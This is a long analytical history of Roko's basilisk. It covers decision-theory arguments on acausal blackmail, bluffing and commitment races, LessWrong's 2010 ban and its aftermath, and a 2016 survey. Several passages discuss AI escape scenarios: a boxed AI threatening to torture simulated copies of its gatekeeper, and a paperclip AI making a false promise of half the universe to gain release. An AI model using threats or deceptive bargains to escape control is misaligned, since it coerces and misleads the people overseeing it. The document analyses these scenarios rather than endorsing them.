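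People do carry out threats even when doing so hurts them, often because others are watching. Jailing a thief does not return what he stole, but it may deter the next thief. Roko's AI would have no future donors to influence, because it only has to be created once. It might want a reputation for keeping its threats, but an AI that controlled the whole world would hardly need one.

Similarly, once Dave has refused, torturing his copies will not get the confined AI out of the box, though it might frighten his replacement. Dave also cannot tell whether the copies exist unless he knows the AI is trustworthy, as Armstrong asked readers to suppose.

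An AI that followed a logical decision theory could still have a reason to carry out its threat, because it would treat its policy as having already influenced the donors who predicted it. Yudkowsky made this point on Reddit in 2014, writing that most decision theories that let rational players cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma also weaken the objection that the punishment comes too late. His own theory was one of them, so he needed other reasons to think the basilisk would fail.

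### Why the AI would rather bluff

Even friendly acausal cooperation requires knowing a good deal about the other player. Yudkowsky wrote that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to set themselves up for acausal blackmail, even if they tried.

He also pointed out that the AI would do best if people believed the threat and it then didn't carry it out. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player does best by defecting while the other player cooperates, expecting cooperation in return. In Roko's scenario, defecting means torturing nobody. Two AIs that knew each other well might be able to rule out this kind of cheating. A human would need enormous effort to do the same, and the only result would be to give the AI a reason to carry out its threat.

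Yudkowsky said there were further obstacles but would not describe them, in case his reasoning had a flaw that somebody could exploit. Outsiders therefore cannot evaluate his whole argument, but the point about bluffing is strong on its own.

Some invented numbers show why. Let *g* be the value to the AI of one person's help, and *c* the cost of punishing one person. Let *q₀* be the share of people who would help without any threat, and *q* the share who would help if the AI had committed itself to punishing everyone else. Without a threat, the AI gets *q₀* × *g* per person on average. With a commitment, it gets *q* × *g* but has to spend (1 − *q*) × *c* on punishment. Committing therefore pays if

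(*q* − *q₀*) × *g* > (1 − *q*) × *c*

Suppose that *g* is 1,000, *c* is 1, and the commitment raises the share of helpers from 1% to 2%. The left side is 10 and the right side is 0.98, so the commitment pays even though nearly everyone ignores it. For a group of 100 people, the totals are:

| The AI's policy | People who help | Value of their help | Cost of punishment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
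| No threat | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| A threat it keeps | 2 | 2,000 | 98 | 1,902 |
| A bluff that nobody can detect | 2 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

If people cannot tell a commitment from a bluff, bluffing gets the AI just as much help without using resources to punish 98 people. Anyone who works this out has no reason to believe the threat, so the share of helpers should fall back towards 1%.

The AI can benefit from carrying out its threat even if people detect bluffs imperfectly. In this example, it does better to carry out the threat if about a tenth of the people the threat persuades would have seen through a bluff. Newcomb's problem requires even less accuracy. With the usual prizes, taking only box B is the better policy if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. But the prediction must depend at least slightly on what the player will actually do. Someone who fears the basilisk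 after reading about it online would be just as afraid if the AI were going to punish nobody, so the AI has nothing to gain by punishing them.

Nate Soares has made a similar argument about promises. He imagines people who have confined an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, and who might release it in return for half the universe. They study its code, understand part of it, and guess that there is a 50% chance it will keep its word, so releasing it seems to be worth a quarter of the universe on average. However, they would also release an AI that intended to cheat, because it could look the same to them. Once free, the AI would gain nothing by keeping its promise and would lose half its paperclips. An AI that made a threat could likewise get away with not carrying it out, because humans cannot tell what it intends.

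A benevolent AI would also count its victims' suffering as part of *c*. With the numbers above, even a commitment everyone could verify would no longer be worth making once *c* rose above about 10, or 1% of the value of one person's help. Roko could reply that help in preventing human extinction is worth vastly more than that. This would make *g* larger, but people still couldn't check whether the AI is bluffing.

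### Refusing to pay

Suppose the threat is credible after all. Yudkowsky and Soares consider how a rational victim should respond to such a threat in a problem called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her victim. She writes a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them. Once the program is running, the blackmailer cannot stop it. It will stop only if the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Because the blackmailer doesn't want to incriminate herself, she runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and her predictions are always right. The victim then learns by letter that the program is running.

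Causal and evidential decision theorists both pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this and so blackmails them. A functional decision theorist compares policies instead. She loses $1,000 if her policy is to pay, because the blackmailer then runs the program, but nothing if her policy is to refuse, because the blackmailer never runs it. She would therefore refuse even after receiving the letter.

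Yudkowsky and Soares then let the blackmailer make mistakes. If there is a 0.09% chance that she wrongly expects a stubborn victim to pay, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, which is still less than $1,000. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 and a functional decision theorist would pay. (The paper gives this second rate as 0.011%, apparently a misprint, because refusing would then cost only $110.)

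Under functional decision theory, the victim in this problem therefore refuses only if the chance of a mistaken threat is smaller than the demand divided by the damage, which is 0.1%. This threshold falls as the punishment grows. For a donor weighing a demand equivalent to ten years of torment against a punishment of a billion years, it is 1 in 100 million, the same as in the simple calculation of expected loss. If the donor thought the AI was more likely than that to punish people who refuse, he should pay by the same reasoning, so the theory alone does not protect him when the threatened punishment can be arbitrarily large.

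In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) pose a harder problem called retro blackmail. A wealthy AI trades on the stock market. A researcher with a reputation for honesty has the AI's original source code and can use it to predict the AI perfectly. The researcher has written a virus that would cost the AI and the researcher $150 million each, and it can be deactivated only if the AI pays $100 million. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if confident that the AI will pay. Before the researcher decides, the AI can rewrite itself so that it will always refuse to pay.

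An AI that follows causal decision theory will not rewrite itself, even though that seems the obvious thing to do. The researcher is working from the old code, which the AI can no longer change. If the AI expects the researcher to release the virus whatever happens, rewriting itself would only increase its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might even pay $49 million to avoid the change, which would leave it $1 million better off by its own calculation.

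An AI that followed a logical decision theory would notice that the researcher's model of it faces the same choice and will choose the same way. If the AI rewrites itself to refuse, so does the model. The researcher then foresees the refusal and never releases the virus.

Evidential decision theorists have a different weakness, which Soares and Fallenstein illustrate with a demand that contains no threat. There is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost an AI $150 million, and a researcher knows whether it will happen. The researcher sends a letter asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI will not pay. An evidential AI pays when it gets the letter, because paying would prove that there is no scandal. The scandal is equally likely whether the AI's policy is to pay or refuse, but paying costs it $100.2 million on average,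 while refusing costs $0.6 million.

In these problems, the researchers and blackmailers predict their victims, whereas Roko's basilisk works only if the victim can predict the AI. Nobody has to decide whether to carry out the threat once the program or the virus is running, so the problems also don't address whether an AI would bother to punish anyone.

The blackmailers also have a lot to lose. The one in mechanical blackmail risks $1,000,000 to gain $1,000, so even if she were willing to gamble, she would have to be more than 99.9% sure that her victim would pay. A stubborn victim can easily deter her. Roko's AI, by contrast, might lose very little by punishing people. In the example with 100 people, making the threat and carrying it out was worthwhile even though 98 of them refused.

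Refusing protects you only if the AI judges people one at a time. An AI that could predict everyone perfectly would threaten only those who would give in, so it would never have to punish anybody. But if the AI had committed to punishing everyone who knew about the risk and kept their money, it would punish you too, provided enough other people had paid to make the policy worthwhile.

### Objections to functional decision theory

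Many people find it absurd to refuse to pay $1,000 when you know that refusing will cost you $1,000,000. The philosopher Will MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that if you are certain what each option will lead to, you should choose the one with the best result, a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs.

His example, in the same critique, is a choice between two boxes. You know that the left box contains a bomb that will slowly burn you to death if you take it. Taking the right box costs $100. A predictor who is almost never wrong simulated you, saw you take the right box, and put the bomb in the left one. You will never meet another agent, so you have no reputation to protect. A functional decision theorist takes the left box. She reasons that if her decision procedure chose left, it would also have chosen left in the simulation, so the predictor would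 not have planted the bomb and she would save $100. Her policy almost always saves people money, but in this case she burns to death.

MacAskill allows that it may sometimes be good for you to be the kind of person who follows functional decision theory, but he thinks this does not make it rational to take the left box when you know what is inside. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that their conclusions about blackmail look odd, but reply that an agent who refuses to pay will hardly ever receive the letter.

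The theory has had little success with academic philosophers. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz writes that he refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. He also thinks the theory is wrong. According to *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, he has called one of the theory's recommendations "insane", and the debate has reached an impasse between people with opposite intuitions.

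Neither causal nor logical decision theory gives Roko's argument much support. An AI that follows causal decision theory will not punish anyone for a decision they have already made. If the AI and the donors all follow a logical theory, the donors have good reason to refuse, and the AI has little to gain by threatening them. The threat is most likely to work if the AI follows a logical theory and the donor follows a causal one. Giving money now could cause the AI to treat the donor better later, so a donor who firmly expected punishment might pay.

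You have to take theories like timeless decision theory seriously to think that the AI might punish you, but someone who follows such a theory has a better reason to refuse the AI's demand than someone who merely expects the AI to follow one. Popular accounts often describe the basilisk instead as dangerous only to people committed to timeless decision theory.

### Telling a threat from a trade

Yudkowsky told Roko, as he had told Armstrong's readers, to accept trades and ignore blackmail, but he still had no proof that this was right. The later papers do not prove it either. Yudkowsky and Soares say they do not know whether functional decision theory is the best possible theory, or even how to define "best" precisely. The solution to retro blackmail relies on working out what would be true if a program gave an output that it does not give, and Soares and Fallenstein say no fully satisfactory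 method for this exists. Nobody has shown that a logical decision theory must give in to blackmail, either.

A policy of accepting trades and refusing threats also requires you to tell them apart, which readers of Armstrong's post found surprisingly hard. If an AI wants paperclips and you offer to make 100 for it, your offer could also be described as a threat not to make them. Wei Dai proposed comparing each deal with what would have happened if neither side had tried to influence the other, though he wasn't sure this could be defined rigorously. By his standard, Roko's AI is making a threat, because the people it punishes would have been better off if it had ignored them.

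The AI's motive may matter too. One reader imagined an AI that is already torturing people and offers to stop in return for something. On this view, you should refuse if it started the torture to extract a concession, but accept if it simply enjoys torture, because the deal could then benefit both sides. Another reader agreed but pointed out that the AI might have chosen, a billion years earlier, to become an AI that enjoys torture in order to have better material for blackmail.

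Wei Dai also worried that caring about people puts an AI at a disadvantage. A hostile AI can create people on its own computers and torture them, but to hurt an AI that cares only about paperclips, it might have to get at that AI's paperclips. Yudkowsky replied that a wise AI of either kind would ignore such threats, which is reassuring only if the hostile AI knows the threats will be ignored before it starts torturing anyone.

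### Racing to commit first

In blackmail, each side does best by committing before the other, whether to carrying out the threat or to refusing it, so both have a reason to hurry. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this could lead powerful AIs to make binding commitments before they have thought them through.

Kokotajlo compares it to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away her steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash. The agents that worry him care only about the future consequences of their choices, not about whether somebody put them in a bad position on purpose. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in and give in to any credible threat.

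An AI could lose the race to one that does not exist yet, because the outcome depends on the order in which the agents learn about each other. If the existing AI works out what a future AI will demand before settling its own policy, it may adapt that policy to the demand. Roko's donor has the same problem, and could avoid it by deciding to refuse before thinking about what the AI might want.

But deciding early can go badly wrong. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies severely. They have slightly different ideas of a fair bargain, so each regards the other's demands as bullying. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war. He also recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks how that would have gone if she had been able to bind herself to carry out the threat.

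Humans rarely make such drastic commitments, but Kokotajlo thinks AIs could easily do so by changing their own code. He also thinks bluffing would be impossible between agents that can read each other's thoughts. Yudkowsky's argument about bluffing does not cover this case, because it assumes that humans cannot read the AI's thoughts. Threats that are carried out are therefore a greater danger between two superintelligences than between a superintelligence and a person in 2010, although simulated people could still be the hostages. Kokotajlo described his claims as weakly held and was not certain the problem was big.

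Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents who act like idiots when they meet someone who seems committed. In his example, two people must agree on how to divide $10, or both get nothing. He thinks $5 each is fair. If the other person insists on $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so they gain nothing by demanding more than a fair share. If they insisted on $9, he could agree with a probability just under 5/9. Committing to the demand earlier would not help them.

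This policy removes the reward for bullying, but against someone who demands $6 anyway, Yudkowsky ends up with about $3.33 on average instead of the $4 he could have had by agreeing. Applied to an AI that deserves nothing from the people it threatens, the same rule would mean never giving in.

Wei Dai answered that he had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009 and did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's example into a general decision theory. He was less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists. Someone else objected that the bully might have made its own commitment before learning how its victims would respond, in which case it would carry on even though it gained nothing. Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky that agents who deserve to be called rational would probably handle such situations well, but he was less confident that the AIs people build would be rational in that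 sense.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an artificial superintelligence could resist this kind of influence by not simulating its opponent until it had committed itself. Within days, its author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" and narrowed the claim: if both sides race to commit and their commitments conflict slightly, the proposal might still stop the conflict from growing into a disaster.

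Another approach is to make failed bargaining less harmful. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent suffering on a vast scale, published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to the way agents bargain that leave every side at least as well off, however the bargaining goes. For example, designers might give an AI a surrogate goal, so that it cares about some otherwise worthless object as much as it cares about people. A blackmailer could then threaten the object instead, and if it carried out the threat, nobody would suffer. This could help an AI that has people to protect, but a human afraid of Roko's basilisk cannot redesign their own goals this way.

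### Pascal's wager and the rival AI

You might find all these objections convincing and still fear the tiny chance that they are wrong, because the punishment could be arbitrarily long. Pascal's wager has the same structure. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, weighed the small sacrifice of believing in God against an infinite reward. By his argument, belief is the better choice as long as the probability that God exists is above zero.

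The standard objection is that there are other possible gods, and one of them might punish you for believing in Pascal's. In the same way, a rival AI might punish the people who helped Roko's. Let *p* be the probability that an AI will punish you for keeping your money, and *r* the probability that an AI will punish you for giving it away. Suppose that both punishments are equally bad, with a size of *L*, and that giving everything away costs you *C*. Giving then makes sense only if

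(*p* − *r*) × *L* > *C*

Suppose giving your money away is as bad for you as ten years of torment, and the threatened punishment is a billion years of it. Giving is then worthwhile only if the chance that it spares you the punishment exceeds the chance that it gets you punished by more than 1 in 100 million. If those chances are 1 in a million and 2 in a million, giving adds a thousand years to your expected punishment, on top of the loss equivalent to ten years.

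A rival of this kind is almost as easy to imagine as Roko's AI. Suppose two groups are trying to build a superintelligence, and each group's AI would prevent the other's from ever running. Whichever AI won would have had the same reason to discourage donations to its competitor as Roko's AI has to encourage donations to itself. Other AIs might reward their supporters and leave everyone else alone, or might not care who supported them.

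In his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky suggested that a friendly AI would probably cancel out the effects of anything people had done in response to real blackmail, so that no superintelligence would have a motive to blackmail anyone. If he was right, money you gave out of fear might achieve nothing, even for the AI you were afraid of.

The rival-AI objection doesn't prove that *p* and *r* are equal. You could argue that people are trying to build AIs that benefit humanity, so an AI that wants to have arrived sooner is more likely than one that wants the opposite. But you would have to show that the difference is more than 1 in 100 million, and nobody can estimate either probability even roughly. Making the punishment longer doesn't solve this problem, because much smaller differences then become decisive. With a punishment of a trillion years, a difference of 1 in 100 billion would be enough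 to determine whether you should give everything away or nothing. A calculation that depends so heavily on guesses is a poor reason to do either.

Yudkowsky had named the general problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. A stranger asks you for $5 and says that if you refuse, he will use powers from outside our universe to kill an unimaginably large number of people. However unlikely you think his claim is, he can name a number of victims large enough to make paying seem worthwhile.

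One way to justify refusing is to limit how much any outcome can matter. If nothing could be worse for you than the equivalent of 100,000 years of torment, and giving everything away would be as bad as ten years of it, you could ignore any chance of punishment below 1 in 10,000. You could instead ignore all very small probabilities, though many small risks can add up to a large one, and any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that a claim becomes less likely as the number of people at stake grows, because very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of so many others. His answer works less well against the basilisk, which can threaten one person with a very long punishment.

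A mugger tells his victim what he wants, but no AI has made any demand of Roko's readers, so they have to imagine both the demand and the punishment. Anyone who decided to obey would first have to choose which of many possible AIs to obey, and could not find out whether they had chosen correctly.

Dave's situation is different because the AI in the box exists and has told him its terms, so an imaginary rival is not much help to him.

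## The written record of the deletion, the ban and the spread, 2010 to 2015

Yudkowsky published his fullest objections to the basilisk in 2014, four years after he had removed it from LessWrong. In July 2010, readers saw only his angry comment, partly in capital letters, and then the deletion of Roko's post. Much of the later dispute about who believed in the basilisk is about how to interpret that comment.

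### The two notices of July 2010

Yudkowsky began by quoting Roko's remark that someone at the Singularity Institute was having terrible nightmares. He then wrote, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot," and told Roko, in capitals, not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail him, because only that could give them a motive to carry out the blackmail.

He said he banned the post to spare people horrible nightmares and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive to follow through on blackmail against anyone foolish enough to think about them in sufficient detail. He doubted that anyone that foolish knew enough detail to do so, and he wasn't sure that he did either.

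Yudkowsky told readers who wondered why he was shouting about a crazy-sounding idea that Roko had potentially given superintelligences more reason to do extremely evil things. He was also dismayed that people could be clever enough to come up with a "genuinely dangerous thought" but not clever enough to keep quiet about it.

Yudkowsky deleted the post and all discussion of it within four hours, according to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*. In a second notice, shorter and calmer than the first, he wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He said this would be reason enough to end the discussion even if nothing in it was true, "which is hopefully the case". He told everyone to stop discussing the topic and said he would ban any further comments on it.

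The nightmares would justify removing the argument even if it were false, just as a forum might remove a gruesome photograph. The worry about motives makes sense only if Roko's argument, or something like it, might be right. Yudkowsky left that possibility open by writing "hopefully".

Some people who had read the post sided with him. One saw an unlikely but extremely bad danger in it, and a less serious one that was already documented in the post. This reader also thought Roko had come to agree that spreading the idea was dangerous.

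Others objected that nobody could estimate how much a blog post changed the chance of a bad AI, or even whether it raised or lowered that chance. Deleting posts made the community look paranoid, which might hinder work on AI safety. One critic warned that this kind of excuse "can be used to justify almost anything" unless it has very strong reasoning behind it.

One commenter questioned the appeal to psychological harm, pointing out that LessWrong users often expressed views that could throw a religious reader into a crisis. The commenter asked what kind of harm was bad enough to make a topic undesirable, and the person arguing the other side admitted to having no satisfactory answer.

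### Roko's regret and the protests of December 2010

Roko left LessWrong and deleted everything he had written there. He came back briefly in December 2010 as Formallyknownasroko, in a thread called *Best career models for doing research?*. Besides regretting the basilisk, he wished he had never followed the link that introduced him to transhumanism, the movement to use technology to overcome human limits, and through it to the singularity. He also wished his mind had never acquired the tools to harm itself so much through a moment's carelessness.

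Another comment in the thread, apparently also Roko's, expresses a more general disappointment. Its author had spent five years on this knowledge, some of it at the Singularity Institute and in Oxford. He had concluded that most people are irrational and selfish, that anyone who tries to help them bears the whole burden, and that the future is "an impending train wreck". These conclusions don't depend on an AI that punishes people. But he also thought that people who had the censored knowledge were right to keep it secret, because releasing it would do more harm than good. Roko clearly took the danger seriously, but his unhappiness is a poor guide to how much the basilisk alone had affected him.

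By then, comments on the topic were disappearing without notice to their authors. One user in the thread had asked for a chance to edit a comment if it was unacceptable. When nobody replied to the comment, the user checked and found it gone. Someone else guessed that the software hid deletions from commenters so that trolls would think people were ignoring them, but another user doubted that this was deliberate.

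According to RationalWiki, a user called waitingforgodel tried to end the censorship by threatening to make the end of the world very slightly more likely each time a moderator censored a post. The user would do this by emailing right-wing bloggers in the hope of bringing about harmful regulation. Yudkowsky did not give in, which was consistent with his advice to Roko about blackmail.

The deletions also made people suspicious of events that had an ordinary explanation. Around the same time, Roko deleted his own comment about a senior member of the Singularity Institute who had criticised him for being unwilling to suffer for the cause. One reader assumed that someone had asked him to delete it, and took this as a sign that the story had no innocent explanation. Roko said he had chosen to delete it, though only after someone told him it was a bad thing to have posted. A researcher who had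 been his roommate in Oxford explained that the two of them had been comparing their reactions to philosophical thought experiments.

The roommate also said that Roko's deleted post was based on garbled versions of his own work at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. He thought there was a small chance that the information could do great harm, so most people were better off without it, though he called this estimate unstable. He believed that Yudkowsky had meant well, but that the deletion was clearly a mistake because it had led more people to read and think about the post, and he said that Yudkowsky recognised this too. He was willing to bet $500 against $50 that LessWrong would not ban another topic in the next 20 months.

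### How the story left the forum

For months, people on LessWrong called Roko's argument "the Forbidden Post". On the day it appeared, a commenter had compared it to Langford's deadly image, and in February 2011 the user cousin_it named it "Roko's basilisk".

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a paragraph about it to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The editor described an idea so horrible that Yudkowsky had to censor it to protect people's sanity, and added, "Yes they really do believe that." The editor had inferred this from Yudkowsky's comments, which are evidence of what he thought but weak evidence of what anyone else thought.

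The paragraph eventually grew into a separate article. RationalWiki explains that distressed LessWrong readers had started emailing its editors for help, because it was almost the only website discussing the idea. Alongside the mockery, the article therefore lists reasons not to worry and suggests frightened readers talk to a therapist.

LessWrong moderators kept removing discussions of the basilisk. RationalWiki's editors say that these discussions were generally full of counterarguments, so the ban made it harder for worried people to find reassurance. If they are right, the ban worked against its first purpose, which was to spare people distress. Their evidence about the emails is private, but it fits the rest of the record. Anyone who wanted to know what was wrong with Roko's argument had to look outside LessWrong, where he had posted it.

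About two and a half years after the deletion, Yudkowsky opened an uncensored thread for LessWrong users on Reddit and joined the discussion. According to RationalWiki's unfriendly account, he kept insisting that his opponents' arguments were flawed but did not explain why. The science fiction writer Charles Stross wrote about the basilisk on his blog in February 2013.

In June 2014, a user of the discussion site MetaFilter posted RationalWiki's description under the title *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014). Many of the people who replied had little other information. One had thought of LessWrong as a low-key forum about cognitive biases. Another tried to reconstruct the argument and found a theory of personal identity, an AI that could simulate the dead, and a supposed motive for torturing them, but couldn't see how they were connected. A third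 pasted in Armstrong's message to Dave as though it were the same argument. Someone else protested that this was LessWrong at its worst, and that MetaFilter would not want to be judged by its own ugliest thread.

A month later, Slate published an article by David Auerbach, who presented the basilisk as dangerous to people who already accepted timeless decision theory. A LessWrong user noted that it had become Slate's most-read recent article. In November 2014, the webcomic xkcd ran a strip about the AI-box experiment, with a joke about Roko's basilisk in the hover text.

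Yudkowsky responded on Reddit's xkcd forum with a long comment attacking RationalWiki. According to the LessWrong thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, the moderators removed it for breaking their rule about being nice, and pointed out that the comic had not mentioned RationalWiki. They later restored an edited version. Several LessWrong users thought he was making things worse. One suggested that MIRI sell plush basilisks to raise money, arguing that people who are already laughing at themselves are hard to mock.

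### What Yudkowsky said he had meant

Yudkowsky explained the deletion at length on Reddit in 2014. He said he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko, called him an idiot and deleted the post. He was shocked that Roko, who thought he had found an idea that would cause future AIs to torture anyone who had it, had promptly put it on the public internet. His objection did not depend on whether the idea worked. He compared Roko's behavior to that of the people in Langford's story who paint the deadly image on walls.

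Yudkowsky denied ever thinking that Roko might be right about an AI following CEV. He said he had dismissed that part but had immediately thought of a class of similar scenarios, and he was afraid that some unknown variant might survive the objections. He saw no reason to keep the post up because he thought reading about such ideas could not benefit anyone.

| | July 2010 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Can thinking about an AI give it a motive for blackmail? | Yes, if you think in sufficient detail | Possibly, in some variant nobody has found |
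| Does anyone know enough for this to happen? | He doubts it | No |
| Would a friendly AI punish people? | He expects it to protect them from blackmail | Obviously not |
| Why remove the post? | Nightmares, and the risk of giving an AI a motive | It might harm readers and could not help them |
| Was he right to react as he did? | He defends his anger | He regrets the yelling and the lack of disclaimers |

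Critics argue that in 2010 Yudkowsky wrote as if he believed Roko's argument. Someone who thinks an argument is false normally says so and explains why. Yudkowsky instead used capital letters, spoke of a genuinely dangerous thought, and told onlookers that Roko might have given superintelligences a motive for evil. Readers could not have known that he was thinking about variants he hadn't mentioned. He largely conceded the point in 2014, when he called it a further error not to have made clear that he didn't believe Roko's claim about CEV.

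But Yudkowsky's 2010 comment does contain some support for the later explanation. He wrote about "superintelligences" and "distant blackmailers" in general, and he looked to a friendly AI to undo the effects of blackmail, which would be strange if he feared punishment by the friendly AI in Roko's post. The roommate also wrote in 2010 that Yudkowsky had already held views on the issue before Roko's post, and that it was more general than friendly AI gone wrong. The roommate belonged to the same circle, so he wasn't a neutral witness, but he wrote this four years before Yudkowsky's explanation on Reddit, so he wasn't defending it.

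The critics are therefore right that Yudkowsky believed in a danger, but it was probably not the one Roko described. He has never withdrawn his belief that some form of acausal blackmail might be possible.

The later text also argues that the post's plausibility didn't matter because the post had no benefit. He had come close to this in the second notice of 2010, where he said that the psychological damage was reason enough. The argument is reasonable for people who have never heard of the basilisk, but much weaker for people who already fear it. They stand to gain a lot from a good rebuttal, and the ban covered rebuttals too.

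The two accounts are also hard to reconcile on harm. In 2010, Yudkowsky reported actual psychological damage, but in 2014 he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had "actually been bitten" by the basilisk. Both statements can be true if being bitten means giving a real AI a motive to hurt you, though a reader who had lost sleep over the idea might have counted that as being bitten.

### Did censorship make the basilisk famous?

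People on both sides of the dispute have used the basilisk as an example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. RationalWiki calls the affair a spectacular failure at controlling supposedly dangerous information, and quotes Yudkowsky's description of the removal as "a huge mistake".

There is some good evidence for this. LessWrong users had often posted silly extensions of the forum's ideas, and according to RationalWiki, other users voted down and ignored almost all of them. They might have done the same to Roko's post. The anonymous wiki editor was also writing about the censorship, so they would have had nothing to report without it.

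The timing is less convincing evidence that suppression spread the argument. Google searches for "Roko's basilisk" took off only in late 2012, more than two years after the deletion, and Slate and xkcd featured it in 2014. The ban was still in force, so journalists could write about it as a forbidden topic, but by then the argument also had a memorable name. It had another advantage over most philosophical ideas, because anyone who repeats it can claim to be putting the listener in danger. One Twitter user compared it to The Game, a prank in which you lose whenever you think about the game and then make your friends lose by telling them.

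When the Slate article came out, a LessWrong user guessed that the basilisk would have become about as well known if Yudkowsky had left it alone. People enjoy inventing stories in which rationality leads to disaster, and they could have linked to Roko's post as proof of what LessWrong believed.

Another user objected more generally in 2015 that we hear about censorship only when it fails, so famous failures are poor evidence of how often it works. As an example, the user said that a program on Reddit's technology forum had removed every post about Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. Yudkowsky's deletion was much less likely to go unnoticed, because people had already read the post, at least one of them had a copy, and he had announced the removal in capital letters.

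The deletion probably made the basilisk better known, especially in the first months and among people who already followed LessWrong. It is much harder to show that the basilisk would have stayed obscure without the deletion.

There is stronger evidence that the ban affected what people heard. LessWrong forbade discussion of the basilisk, so RationalWiki was the main source for several years. In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, one user argued that Yudkowsky had little reason to complain that people learned of the basilisk from RationalWiki, since he had stopped them from learning about it on LessWrong. Another replied that someone who helps cause a misrepresentation still has the right to object to it. Both can be right, since Yudkowsky was responsible for the lack of an alternative but not for what RationalWiki's editors wrote.

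### The end of the ban

LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015, a little over five years after the deletion. Rob Bensinger announced the change in a post about common misconceptions, and the forum published a wiki page that explained Roko's argument and what had happened to it.

Bensinger blamed much of the basilisk's reputation on LessWrong's own moderation. He also traced how RationalWiki's mistake about the purpose of Roko's argument spread through the press. RationalWiki cited nobody who had used the basilisk to raise money, but other websites repeated the mistake, including Business Insider, which told readers they had better help the robots. Bensinger thought the mistake mattered because trying to extort money with a bad argument is much worse than running a blog where someone once posted one.

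He also wrote that LessWrong users had never generally accepted Roko's argument. This is hard to check from the written record. Users who laughed at the post and moved on left no comments, and neither did those who were frightened but kept quiet. Moderators had deleted many of the rebuttals, Roko had removed his own writing, and some worried readers had confided only in RationalWiki's editors. The surviving comments come from people who cared enough to argue, and many were arguing about censorship. The anonymous editor therefore could not infer what other users believed from Yudkowsky's outburst, nor could Bensinger infer it from the public objections.

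He invited readers to direct anyone with questions to LessWrong, where moderators could still delete particularly poor discussions of the basilisk.

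## Who believed it and who was harmed, from a survey and case reports

Five months after LessWrong lifted its ban, the organisers of a community survey asked readers whether Roko's argument was correct. They wanted to reach the LessWrong "diaspora", people who had moved to related blogs, as well as those who still used the forum. According to *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*, the survey ran from 24 March to 1 May 2016 and had 3,083 respondents. The organisers gave the basilisk a whole section because they thought one or two questions would leave too much room for speculation.

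Of the 2,077 people who answered the opening question, 1,521 knew what the basilisk was, 158 had only heard of it, and 398 had not heard of it. Asked where they had read the argument, 323 people named Roko's own post, the most common answer. Many of them had probably seen a copy, since Yudkowsky deleted the original within hours. RationalWiki followed with 314. News articles and xkcd together accounted for only 132, so the publicity of 2014 had introduced few of these people to the idea.

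### How many thought Roko was right

When the organisers asked whether Roko's argument was correct, 75 people (5.1%) said yes and 1,055 (71.8%) said no. The other 339 (23.1%) said the argument was correct but its conclusions did not apply for other reasons.

Some of the 75 may not have meant their answer. In a 2013 poll, about 4% of Americans agreed that lizard people control society, and Scott Alexander named this background rate of joking and mistaken answers the "lizardman constant". If 4% of the 1,469 people who answered the basilisk question were joking or careless, that would account for about 59 of the 75. The survey's analyst regretted not including a control question, such as whether Barack Obama is a hippopotamus, to measure the rate among these respondents.

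Eight of the 75 had also said that they did not know what the basilisk was. The organisers had put an invented story in the survey's list of fiction as a trap. Seven people claimed to have read all of it, but only one of them said Roko was right.

The true number could instead be higher, because people who believed the argument might have been ashamed to admit it. Only eight people refused to say whether they had heard of the basilisk but answered the question about depression that followed the section, so few believers can have hidden by skipping questions. More could have lied, but the analyst doubted this because they had met quite a few LessWrong users and were fairly sure that none would call the basilisk correct. The analyst also thought that all of them would be offended to be asked. This is weak evidence against lying, because someone who finds the question offensive is unlikely to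 answer yes even if it is true.

It is also unclear what people meant by "correct". Someone could agree with Roko that an AI following CEV might punish its own supporters and still feel safe, because nobody has built one. A person who had learned the argument from a retelling, as advice to help the AI or suffer, would be agreeing with a different claim.

The answer in between is even harder to interpret. Someone might choose it because they think the argument is logically valid but has a false premise, or because they think a rational person would refuse to give in to the threat. The 339 people who chose it were about as likely to donate to MIRI as those who said no, which suggests that they didn't feel threatened. It would be misleading to add them to the 75 and report that 28% of the community believed in the basilisk.

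### Who thought such ideas were dangerous

The organisers asked separately whether thought experiments like the basilisk are dangerous, and the 1,509 people who answered were almost evenly divided:

| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No | 809 | 53.4% |
| Yes, because they make everybody involved look foolish | 253 | 16.7% |
| Yes, for social reasons, for example because a cult might use them | 194 | 12.8% |
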